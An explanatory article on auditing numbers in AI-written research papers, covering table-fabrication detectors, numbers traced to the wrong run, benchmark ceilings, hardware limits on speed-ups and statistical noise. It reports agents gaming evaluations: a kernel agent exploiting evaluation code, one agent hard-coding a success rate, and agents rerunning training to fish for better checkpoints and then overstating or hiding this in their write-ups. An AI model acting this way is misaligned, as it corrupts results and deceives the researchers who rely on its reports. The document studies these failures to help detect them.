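The best version of the program combines all the features. It takes the median of each feature over a paper's tables and passes the medians to a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote. The researchers trained the forest on papers by GPT-4o and by humans, then chose a threshold meant to flag 5% of human papers.

| | Test on GPT-4o papers | Test on GPT-5.2 papers |
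|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.987 | 0.883 |
| Invented papers flagged | 182 of 195 (93%) | 43 of 197 (22%) |
| Human papers flagged | 11 of 203 (5%) | 11 of 203 (5%) |

The paper prints only the rates, but each one fits a single whole number of papers.

The program missed almost four in five of GPT-5.2's papers despite an AUC of 0.883. AUC is the share of all pairs of one invented and one human paper in which the invented paper scores higher, so it stays high as long as invented papers usually score above typical human papers. But the program flags an invented paper only if it scores above nearly all human papers, and most of GPT-5.2's papers don't.

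Even 22% is probably optimistic, because it comes from the best of six versions of the program that the researchers tried on the GPT-5.2 papers. The other five caught between 3% and 17%. Picking the best version after seeing the results tends to favour one that did well by chance.

The threshold is also unreliable, because the researchers set it using only 51 human papers, and 5% of 51 is two or three papers. In a further experiment with different training papers and perplexity models, thresholds meant to flag 5% of human papers actually flagged between 4% and 17%. One combination caught 90% of GPT-5.2's papers but also flagged 15% of the human ones.

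### How many flags are right

Someone who uses the program wants to know how likely it is that a flagged paper is invented. The detection rate doesn't answer this, because the answer also depends on how common invented papers are. If b is the share of papers that are invented, t is the share of those that the program flags and f is the share of human papers that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

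Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers and 10% of them have invented tables. If GPT-4o wrote those tables, the program flags 933 of the 1,000 papers with invented tables. It also flags 486 (5.4%) of the 9,000 papers with real tables, so 66% of its 1,419 flags are correct. If GPT-5.2 wrote the invented tables, the program flags only 218 of the papers containing them and the same 486 papers with real tables, so 31% of its flags are correct.

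| Share of papers that are invented | Flags that are right, GPT-4o | Flags that are right, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 4% |
| 10% | 66% | 31% |
| 50% | 95% | 80% |

Nobody knows which row applies to a real conference. The researchers ran the program on 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, and it flagged 17. If its false alarm rate had been 5%, it would have flagged about 73 papers even if every table was genuine. The rate must have been much lower on these papers, so the 17 flags can't be used to estimate how many tables were invented, and it's possible that none were.

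*FABSCORE* compared 144 papers written by AI systems with their code. At least one result failed to match the code or its output in 10.0% of papers from the best source and 81.5% of papers from the worst. Chen, Zhao and colleagues call all these mismatches fabrications, so the term covers errors such as a wrongly implemented formula as well as invented numbers.

### Suspicion and contradiction

A failed GRIM test shows that a reported accuracy is impossible, regardless of how rare invented papers are or which model wrote the table. A high score from the program, based on a tidy table with few decimals, only makes it more likely that the table was invented, and how much more likely depends on the model.

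Many invented tables pass the exact checks, so passing them is little evidence that the results are real. In GPT-5.2's paper on clinical notes, the retrieval and reranking times add up to the printed total for all four methods, and the scores that appear in two tables match. In another of its papers, all four averages in one table are correct when recomputed from the cells.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, deliberately tested the same limit with 74 altered reports of scientific calculations. In 49 of them, the report, the results file and the log did not all match. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same wrong result into all three. A program that traced each number to its source flagged all 49 inconsistent reports and none of the 25 consistent ones.

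An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case, the code implied a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of the 23 flags were based on wrong calculations. The auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 unaltered reports, but in eight of those it had found real mistakes that Dong made while preparing the reports. This approach needs the code, and the calculations were small enough to do by hand, so it wouldn't help a reader who has only a table of accuracies from models that took weeks to train.

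### Limits of the program

*TAB-AUDIT* describes its program as a screening tool for deciding which papers to check by hand, not as evidence of misconduct. One reason is that the software that extracts tables from the papers makes mistakes with merged cells and complicated layouts, so a table can look strange even if all its numbers are genuine.

The tests may understate this problem. While building FabTab, the researchers dropped papers that the software couldn't process: 9.5% of the human papers but only 1.7% of GPT-4o's. The dropped papers probably included the most awkward human tables, which a conference using the program would also have to handle.

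Taking the median over all the tables in a paper also hides a plausible kind of fraud, in which an author runs four real experiments and invents a fifth. Four of the five tables are normal, so the median will be too.

#### Later tests

GPT-5.2 is no longer a current model, so detection rates for today's models may be even lower. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test in *Science or Slop?*, but they looked at the structure of whole papers rather than the numbers in tables. They compared 390 AI-generated papers with human-written ones on similar topics. Their combined score measures six features, such as text that repeats earlier sections and tables that no other section mentions.

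The pattern is much the same as with GPT-5.2's tables. The combined score has an AUC of 0.854 but catches only 27% of the AI papers when it flags 5% of the human ones. Binoculars, a well-known detector of AI-written prose, catches 24%. Counting the tables and figures that other sections never refer to, which measures just one of the six habits, catches 65%.

That signal is also easy to remove. When Oh and colleagues described the habits to a model, including where in a paper they occur, the model added references throughout the conclusion until the score was better than the human average. Most of the new references supported no claim. The number patterns in *TAB-AUDIT* look just as easy to remove, since a prompt could ask for wider tables, uneven trends and a column of correctly calculated gains. *TAB-AUDIT* doesn't test this.

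#### Agents that run code

The invented papers in FabTab come from a model that could only write text. Research agents can also run code, so the numbers they report may look different. Of the 206 results that Chen and colleagues found to conflict with the output of the code, only six (2.9%) were mathematically impossible. For 85.9% of the 206, the evidence was a stored log or results file with a different value.

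An agent can use code to make up numbers. One paper submitted to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the main author, reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5%, defined as the share of attempts that reached the goal. Chen and colleagues found that the code took a fixed success rate of 0.85 and added noise from a standard random number generator. Digits made this way lack the skew found in numbers that language models write themselves. They would also match the log, because they are real program output.

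## Papers by research agents: real numbers reported for the wrong experiment

A research agent can run an experiment, save the right result and still report a different number in its paper. Often the reported number is real but comes from another experiment, metric or run. Such numbers pass many arithmetic checks because an experiment produced them. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from a benchmark that required agents to submit their files along with their papers.

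### Fifteen open problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 15 follow-ups that ten scientists proposed to their own published or forthcoming papers. The problems come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and Lee and colleagues class only three as scientific machine learning. Each of nine agents received the original paper with its code and data, ran new experiments, and submitted a follow-up paper with its own code and logs. The agents' instructions included a rule that every number in the new paper had to trace to the logs.

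OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, acting as judge, graded each of the 135 submissions four times. Only 21 passed the integrity gate. GPT-6 Astra had written 11 of these itself, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four. The other six agents had no passes, and no submission met all the criteria for integrity, completeness and scientific quality.

Lee and colleagues call the 114 failures "not honest", which seems too harsh. Each submission had to pass all of its integrity items, of which there were about 18. An agent that passed each item 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all of them on only about 40% of its papers. The recorded failures include a paper that reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine, and another that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320.

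Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined all 540 judgments item by item. Items comparing the paper with the code failed 52% of the time, and items tracing numbers to the files failed 38%. Items about blatant cheating, such as writing results directly into the code, failed 1% of the time or less.

The verdicts depend on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions using the same criteria, and it passed 12, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed six of them. Both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's two agents, so GPT-6 Astra's lead probably doesn't come only from grading its own work.

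### Labelling the numbers by hand

A failed item doesn't show whether a number was invented or came from the wrong place. To find out, Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions, one of which contained no numbers that their software could extract. They left out whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years, and numbers with only one significant digit.

For each number, an annotator saw the surrounding text and the three best matches in the agent's files, and could also open other files. The annotator then chose one of four labels:

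| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | No file supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, such as a threshold, or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) had the wrong source. The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had accepted, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%.

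These are some of the mix-ups:

- One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its new method, but the matching value in the files was the standard deviation of a different version's error.
- Another reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, which the files recorded for the baseline.
- A third presented a single seed's error as the average over three seeds.

The labels have some weaknesses. Both annotators co-wrote the study, and the second labelled only 48 of the numbers. They agreed on 45 of these, but only after the first annotator had revised four labels that broke the written rules. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source".

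Some of the six numbers marked "not found" came from earlier literature, and an agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them, so the label doesn't mean that a number was invented.

The label "wrong source" is also not conclusive, because the files contain so many numbers that a match can be a coincidence. For example, one paper's multiplier of 1.57 matched a timing of 1.57 seconds. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues altered the last digits of numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the files. An invented number could therefore easily have received this label too.

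They say only a few of the 47 numbers matched an unrelated line, so misattribution is probably the main problem. But we can't tell from the four-in-five figure how many numbers the agents invented.

### Swaps that arithmetic can catch

Suppose one model gets 307 of 500 questions right and another gets 316, for scores of 61.4% and 63.2%. If an agent reports the second score for the first model, a granularity check won't catch the error, because both scores are possible on 500 questions. The check also won't catch an agent swapping the scores of two seeds or two versions of a method on the same test set.

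Other swaps leave a trace:

| Swap | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|
| A score from a test set of another size | Granularity |
| One seed's score printed as the average | Joint test of the mean and the spread |
| A spread printed as a mean | Size of the number, sometimes granularity |
| One of several scores taken from another model | Joint test of the confusion matrix |
| A wrong cell beside a correct average or gain | Recalculation from the cells |
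| A wrong value in one of two places | Comparison of the text and the table |

How often a granularity check catches a score reported for the wrong test set depends on the sizes of both sets. Scores on 200 examples are multiples of 0.5 points, and scores on 500 are multiples of 0.2. If a score from the smaller set appears in the larger set's column, the check catches it only if it ends in .5, as half of the possible scores do. If a score from the larger set appears in the smaller set's column, the check catches it unless it ends in .0, so it catches four out of five possible scores.

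A single seed's score reported as an average always passes a check of the average alone, but checking it together with the standard deviation can reveal the error. Suppose three runs on 100 questions gave 84, 85 and 87 correct answers, so the mean is 85.3 and the sample standard deviation is 1.5. If the agent reports the first seed's score as the average, the table shows 84.0 ± 1.5. No three whole numbers have that mean and standard deviation, although the pair would be possible if 1.5 were a standard error.

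In a table of accuracies, a spread of 1.5% printed as a mean would stand out among scores in the eighties. It would also be impossible as a mean over three runs of 100 questions, because four correct answers out of 300 give 1.3% and five give 1.7%. But in the labelled example, 0.045 looked like a normal error value, and errors of that kind have no useful granularity. The same is true of many of the physical quantities in *Into the Unknown*, so arithmetic would catch even fewer swaps there than in a typical machine-learning paper.

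A printed average can expose a wrong cell if the agent calculated the average before making the mistake. With four datasets, printing 63.2 instead of 61.4 in one cell should put the average of the printed cells 0.45 points away from the printed average, far more than rounding allows. If a program calculates the average from the wrong cell, the two averages match and the check misses the error.

### Why searching the files isn't enough

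A checker with access to the run files can search them for each number in the paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried this, counting a match whenever a value in a result file rounded to the printed number. The search matched all 158 traceable numbers, but it also matched 50 of the 53 unsupported ones. After weighting, the match rate for unsupported numbers was 87% in one of their two samples and 95% in the other.

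The search doesn't catch misattributed numbers because they do appear in the files. One agent's paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries, and the best match was a configuration setting.

### Matching the words around a number

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around the number with the words in the file entry. It works in four steps:

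1. Collect the words around the printed number. In a table, these come from the row label, column header and caption.
2. Find every entry in the result files that rounds to the number, leaving out bulk data such as very long lists.
3. Score how well the words match.
4. Repeat the search with up to ten decoys, which are wrong values close to the printed one. Accept the number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's.

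The score is

shared words / √(words in either place × words around the printed number)

Suppose nine words surround the printed number and the file entry has six, with three in common. Together they contain 12 different words, so the score is 3 / √(12 × 9), or 0.29.

A sentence in one paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. A result file contained 0.87487 under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38, higher than any of the decoys. The configuration setting that matched 0.1000 scored only 0.11, so the checker didn't accept that number.

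The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers that were real claims, and the annotators had labelled 78 of those 85 (92%) traceable. Matching the words is the main way the checker excludes misattributed numbers. The decoys mainly protect against coincidental matches, and adding them cut the share of deliberately wrong values that passed from 18.9% to 1.3%.

Of the 126 numbers the checker didn't certify, 80 were traceable, so treating every uncertified number as an error would have been wrong almost two times out of three. The checker often missed a number because the sentence contained several results, which diluted the match, or because another entry with a vague name scored higher.

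Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, made the opposite trade-off. Given the same text and file entries as the annotators, it recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. Of the 129 numbers not used to tune the methods, the model and the checker both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. Recalculating each number from the raw data as the agent writes it avoids much of this guesswork, but a reader of the finished paper no longer has that option.

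#### Differences between agents

Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the checker on 99 of the 135 submissions. Most of the others had files that were too large to process.

| Agent | Passed the integrity gate (of 15) | Integrity items passed | Numbers certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 8% |
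| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 12% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 17% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 17% |

They attribute the large gap in the last column to how traceable the agents' numbers are, because the checker recognised about the same share of traceable numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol as for the other agents in the labelled sample. The table suggests otherwise. If the checker certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 92% of those certificates were right, it must have recognised at least 70% of that agent's traceable numbers, about twice its average in the labelled samples (34% in one and 39% in the other after weighting). GPT-6 Astra's files must be unusually easy to match, perhaps because the entries have clearer names. The figure for GPT-6 Astra also comes from only four papers with 113 numbers.

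Claude Opus 5.5 did well with the judge but had few certified numbers. This may be because the judge had only two or three items per submission for tracing numbers, so it mostly checked the headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that this agent reports its headline results correctly and is less careful with the rest, but they would need more labelled numbers to confirm this.

### Audits with and without the run files

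Earlier agent-written papers also contained wrong numbers. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested an early research agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI, running on GPT-4o. Five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. Four of the seven papers it produced contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers, according to the summary in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). This count doesn't separate invented numbers from misattributed ones, and agents have improved a great deal since.

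A paper that reports only the experiment with the best test score can have a results table in which every number is correct and consistent with the others. *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) studied two research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, and found that both tended to use test scores to choose which experiment to report. When the researchers reversed the order of the test scores among five candidate experiments, Agent Laboratory chose the one with the best training and validation results 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5%.

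Luo and colleagues measured how much a project's logs and code help an auditor. They gave a language model a balanced set of sound and flawed projects, with rules for recognising five kinds of flaw. It judged 53.7% of the projects correctly from the paper alone (F1 0.42) and 81.5% when it also had the logs and code (F1 0.81).

Assuming half the projects were flawed, we can rebuild approximate confusion matrices from these scores. By this estimate, the auditor with only the paper caught about a third of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound ones. With the files, it caught nearly four in five flawed projects and wrongly flagged about one in six sound ones.

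The 53.7% fails a simple granularity check. Luo and colleagues report a sample size of 200, but 107 correct verdicts would give 53.5% and 108 would give 54.0%. The mismatch may be harmless, since the overall score is an average over the five kinds of flaw, which may have had different numbers of cases. The large gap between the two audits doesn't depend on the last digit.

The experiment tested for flawed methods, such as training on test data, not for individual wrong numbers. The researchers planted some of the flaws and wrote detection rules for them, so the auditor may do worse on problems nobody anticipated.

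#### A clue in the last digit

Both agents sometimes tested on fewer examples than they should have, or on data they had made up, without saying so in the paper. The last digits of the scores may reveal this. In the 2025 version of *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah), a table lists 20 test accuracies from Agent Laboratory to two decimal places. The test set had 10,000 examples, so about two of the 20 scores should end in zero, but 17 do.

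Testing on only 500 or 1,000 examples would explain this, because every score would then be a multiple of 0.1%. Rounding to one decimal and adding a zero later would also explain it. The researchers inspected the runs and found a reduced dataset in one of the 17 cases and a synthetic one in another. For the other 15, the pattern is a reason to look at the logs.

#### Checking papers against their code

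Chen and colleagues ran a larger test with FabScore, a program that compares AI-written papers with their code. A coding agent extracts the results from a paper, looks for contradictions in the code and logs, and reruns experiments where necessary. FabScore checked 6,978 claims from 144 papers. It verified half of them, found that 21.2% conflicted with the code or its output, and could not settle the remaining 28.8%.

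A swap can't explain some of these conflicts. One paper reported an improvement of about 10 percentage points, but the results file gave 2.2, and no file contained a value near 10.

The Agents4Science conference also used AI reviewers. FabScore found 1,027 conflicts in 38 of its papers, and the AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 142 of those conflicts (13.8%). They caught 32.5% of the wrong results but 10.2% of the experiments that differed from their description. Most of the reviews that caught something did so by spotting a contradiction within the paper, and only 4.1% pointed to a mismatch with the code.

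When FabScore runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it rarely raises false alarms but misses many real conflicts. In a test on 30 papers, human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 conflicts this version found, and 270 of the 337 found by a version running on OpenAI's Codex. If the two versions extracted similar lists of claims, the Claude Code version missed at least 128 real conflicts in those papers. Chen and colleagues used it for the full set of 144 papers because it raised fewer false alarms, so the true share of conflicting claims is probably well above 21.2%.

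## Gains too large for the benchmark or the baseline

A result can match the run files, pass every arithmetic check and still be hard to believe. To judge it, a checker needs facts from outside the paper: how many errors the benchmark's answer key contains, how fast the hardware is, what the baseline scored when other people ran it, and how much scores vary across repeated runs of the same setup. Most of these checks can only show that a gain is implausible, but the hardware check can sometimes show that it is impossible.

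### Scores above the ceiling

If a share e of a benchmark's official answers is wrong, a model that gives the true answer to every question scores 1 − e. A model that truly gets a share a of the questions right, on a test with c answer options, scores about

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e / (c − 1)

The last term covers cases where the model's wrong answer happens to match a wrong official answer. If the model's true accuracy is 95%, 2% of the official answers are wrong and each question has four options, this term adds only 0.03 percentage points. A score clearly above 1 − e therefore suggests that the model is reproducing the wrong official answers, most likely because it saw them in training.

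Choosing e is difficult. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took samples from 15 older benchmarks and inspected every question that at least one of several language models got wrong. Some of these questions had a wrong answer in the key, and many more were contradictory, ambiguous or missing information. The next table gives two possible ceilings for four of the benchmarks, calculated from the paper's counts. GSM8K and SVAMP contain school arithmetic problems, TabFact has true-or-false statements about tables, and DROP is a reading test.

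| Benchmark | Flawed questions | Of these, wrong keys | Ceiling if every flawed question is lost (%) | Ceiling if only wrong keys are lost (%) | Average model's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 27 of 300 | 1 | 91.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 |
| SVAMP | 30 of 300 | 3 | 90.0 | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| TabFact | 30 of 200 | 3 | 85.0 | 98.5 | 91.4 |
| DROP | 47 of 250 | 6 | 81.2 | 97.6 | 88.6 |

The average model beats the lower ceiling on all four, so a checker who used it would flag ordinary scores. Models often guess what the author of a bad question meant. On the GSM8K sample, removing or correcting the flawed questions cut the average number of errors from 10.1 to 5.2, so the models were marked wrong on only about five of the 27 flawed questions.

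The higher ceiling is safer but imprecise. Finding one wrong answer key in a sample of 300 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.8% in the whole benchmark, so the true ceiling for GSM8K could be as low as 98.2%. A better test is to check the model's answers to questions whose keys are known to be wrong. If it keeps giving the official wrong answer, it has probably memorised the test.

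It also helps to recompute a benchmark's error rate from the number of flawed questions. Vendrow and colleagues put the error rate of GSM8K at 5% in their introduction, but 27 flawed questions out of 300 is 9%. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the 5%, although it uses labels that mark 88 of 997 questions (8.8%) as invalid.

Truong and colleagues use statistics to find flawed benchmark questions. Models with high total scores should do better on a sound question than models with low ones, so the method flags questions that show the opposite pattern. Across nine benchmarks, experts found real flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions. Revising GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest in the ranking to second place, so a small lead among strong models may only reflect which of them agrees more often with wrong answer keys.

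### Speed-ups that the hardware can't deliver

Some machine-learning papers report faster programs instead of better scores. Many concern GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. A kernel has to do its arithmetic and move its data, and the chip limits the rate of both. *KernelShift* (2026), a benchmark for agents that optimise kernels, gives the shortest possible time as

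t = max(W / P, Q / B)

where W is the number of operations, P is the number that the chip can do per second, Q is the number of bytes to move and B is the number of bytes that it can move per second.

For Nvidia's A40 GPU, *CUDABench* (2026) gives 37.4 trillion single-precision operations and 696 billion bytes per second. These are the limits for two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns:

| Operation | Time for the arithmetic | Time to move the data | Shortest possible time |
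|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices | 3.67 ms | 0.29 ms | 3.67 ms |
| Add the matrices | 0.0004 ms | 0.29 ms | 0.29 ms |

If the existing program multiplies the matrices in 5 ms, a new one can be at most 1.36 times as fast. A tenfold speedup would mean that the new program uses lower precision, needs fewer operations or isn't doing the work.

#### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes GPU kernels. The company's paper reported improvements on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times and speed-ups of at least 50 times for a few operations. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes Sakana AI's claim of kernels up to 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, the standard software library.

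An outside reader found cheating in some of the kernels. Sakana AI then admitted the problem. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's statement that the agent had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that in some cases let it avoid the check for correct output.

A later paper by Lange and colleagues corrected the evaluation. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that their paper describes false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and that the overall speed-up on 200 tasks fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times once the researchers excluded the flawed tasks. The original median of 1.52 covers a different set of tasks, but it is much closer to the corrected figure, probably because a few extreme values hardly move a median.

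Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common tricks on the same collection of tasks. Some kernels do nothing and pass because the test program reads their output from memory that still holds the right answer. The hardware limit exposes these on large inputs, because they finish in far less time than moving the data would take. Other programs contain a new kernel but never call it, or hand the work to an existing library. Those run at speeds the hardware allows, so someone has to read the code to catch them.

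#### Large speed-ups that are possible

A very large speed-up can be real. One of the operations for which Sakana AI reported a speed-up of at least 50 times was multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on the diagonal. This multiplication only rescales each row of the other matrix, but a general multiplication program performs all 137 billion operations, nearly all of them on zeros. On the A40, rescaling could take as little as 0.19 ms, against 3.67 ms for the general program. That is a gain of 19 times, and the gap widens for larger matrices. The hardware limit applies to the new program's time in milliseconds, so a speed-up can't be checked against it if the paper prints only the ratio.

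*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) notes that the simple formula can greatly overestimate the speed a kernel can reach when the operation has little opportunity to reuse data. A checker who uses the formula will therefore miss some impossible claims. *SOL-ExecBench* instead calculates tighter limits for 235 problems on Nvidia's B200 GPU and scores kernels against those. The simple formula can also produce false alarms if the data fits in the chip's cache, which is much faster than its main memory. *KernelShift* avoids these by using the rate of whichever level of memory holds the data.

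### Gains that come from a weak baseline

A gain can look large because the baseline did badly. A reader can check this by finding the baseline's published score on the same benchmark and comparing the set-ups. In the invented results table near the start, the new method beats the baseline on dataset B by 67.0 to 64.2. If the paper that introduced the baseline had reported 67.5 on the same 500 examples, the gain of 2.8 points would become a loss of 0.5.

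The baseline's lower score may have an innocent cause, such as a different prompt, an older version of the model or fewer attempts per question. Even a setting that is the same for every method can favour one of them. Xu and colleagues found that a fixed limit on answer length made their most effective training method look like the most harmful one. If the new method was tuned for weeks and the baseline wasn't tuned at all, the comparison also measures the effect of tuning.

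*KernelShift* shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The agents started from simple reference code, and on each of four groups of kernels, every agent's code ran 2.4 to 19.8 times as fast as the reference. Compared with faster versions written by human experts, Claude Opus 4.8's kernels were 2.57 times as fast on one group but only 0.70 times as fast on another. A paper on that second group could truthfully report a speed-up of at least 2.4 times over the reference code, even though the experts' code is faster.

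When a paper compares its method with two baselines, the numbers have to agree:

speed-up over the simple code = speed-up over the expert code × the expert code's speed-up over the simple code

This also holds for geometric means over the same kernels, which multiply in the same way. It doesn't hold for ordinary averages.

Unequal training time can also create a gain. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, agents try to invent a training technique that matches a recent human one they haven't seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to match a human technique called SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that was within the rules, the figure fell to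 15%.

### Comparing a gain with its noise

Two scores that each carry some noise have a noisier difference. If the two methods have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ over k₁ and k₂ seeds, the standard error of the gain is

√(s₁² / k₁ + s₂² / k₂)

On dataset A of the invented table, the methods score 71.2 ± 0.8 and 74.7 ± 0.8 over three seeds. The gain is 3.5 points, with a standard error of 0.65 across seeds, so variation between seeds is unlikely to explain it. But the test set has only 200 examples. If each method had been tested on a separate set of 200, the standard error of the gain from the choice of examples would be about 4.4 points, which is larger than the gain.

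Both methods answered the same examples, though, and the ones that both got right or both got wrong say nothing about which is better. If only the new method solves b of n examples and only the old one solves c, the gain is (b − c) / n and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose that on 500 tasks the new method solves 40 that the old one missed and misses 25 that the old one solved. The gain is 3.0 points with a standard error of 1.6. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. This calculation needs the results for each task, which papers rarely print.

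In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks with three models and two sets of agent software. They conclude that a reported improvement of two or three points may be only noise. This is a problem because most papers report a single run on the benchmark.

Agents can be misled by the same noise. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes an agent that was choosing training data to improve a model's ability to follow instructions. The untrained model scored 0.4732 on all 541 prompts. A later version scored 0.52 on a sample of 50 prompts, where the standard error was 0.07, and the agent pursued this apparent gain for a while. On the full set, all the trained versions scored lower than the original model.

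The number of runs needed rises quickly as the gain shrinks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% threshold, each method needs about

16 × (standard deviation / gain)²

runs. With a standard deviation of 0.75 points, that is 9 runs for a gain of one point and 36 for half a point. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which tested coding agents repeatedly on one task, estimates that detecting a model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each version. Telling the agents apart on the same model would take 39 to 113. A paper that ranks similar agents after three runs each may have the right order, but its data can't establish it.

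### The best of many runs

Researchers can also turn noise into a gain by running the same method many times and reporting the best score. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of k runs beats the true average by a predictable amount:

| Runs | Best run's expected lead, in standard deviations | In points, for a standard deviation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.87 |
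| 10 | 1.54 | 1.15 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.88 |

If a method is no better than its baseline but gets 20 runs to the baseline's one, its best run will typically appear to gain about 1.4 points. That run will score higher than the baseline 95% of the time, because each of the 21 runs is equally likely to be the highest.

When the two agents in InnovationEval failed to make progress, both reran nearly identical training runs and let chance improve their scores. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its technique did not improve performance, yet its write-up claimed an improvement and mentioned the reruns only in passing. Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns.

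The best score comes from a real run, so it passes the earlier checks. The table above helps only if the paper states the number of runs and their spread. A gain of about the size expected from luck then deserves no credit. Without those figures, rerunning the chosen version with fresh seeds should remove any advantage that came from luck.

Reporting the best run can be legitimate if it is disclosed. *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents, openly reports each agent's best score over three runs, but this still favours agents with more variable scores. If two agents had the same average but standard deviations of 0.5 and 2 points, the more variable one would typically be reported about 1.3 points higher.

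Selection also happens inside systems that improve themselves step by step, trying a change and keeping it if the score goes up. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) tested such systems and found that single steps picked out real improvements no better than chance. Independent re-evaluation showed that the gains recorded during the runs were mostly noise. Separate runs of the same method differed by as much as the published gaps between methods.

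The highest scores may also need checking because the runs behind them may have broken the task's rules. *Identical Runs, Different Results* reports that a disproportionate share of its highest scores came from such runs. Anyone who picks the highest-scoring run before auditing the runs is therefore likely to pick one that broke the rules.

### The gain of a model that didn't change

Formulas for noise depend on assumptions, and unusual measures may not have a formula. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by evaluating an untrained model in the same way as the trained ones. Because that model had no training, any gain it shows is false, and its measured result is what to expect when there is no real gain.

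One measure of whether training gives a model new abilities counts the problems that the model never solved before training but solved at least once afterwards. In a test of this measure, an untrained model failed 25 of 60 AIME problems on all 128 attempts. In a second evaluation, still without training, it solved seven of those 25, an apparent gain of 28%.

Each of the seven came from a single lucky answer. A problem that a model solves on average once in 200 attempts has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts, and then a 47% chance of being solved at least once in the next 128. The same measure gave 32% for a model trained on its own correct answers, and 17% to 36% for three models trained on majority votes. These results are all within the range that untrained models produced.

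Requiring two correct answers cut the false gain to zero in that comparison, but this single null measurement misled Xu and colleagues. Each of their experiments began with an evaluation of the untrained model, which gave them 11 evaluations and 110 ordered pairs to compare. Across all the pairs, the stricter rule still produced false gains on 5.8% of the problems, and on 13.6% in the worst pair.

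They eventually pooled all 11 evaluations, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem, and tested each trained model's count of correct answers against the pool. The test calculates how often chance alone would give the trained model that many correct answers, with a correction for testing many problems. They found no gains when they ran the test on evaluations of the untrained model that they had kept out of the pool.

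Training on answers from a stronger model produced real gains on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times, while three forms of self-training improved zero to two. The evidence was inconclusive for the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved.

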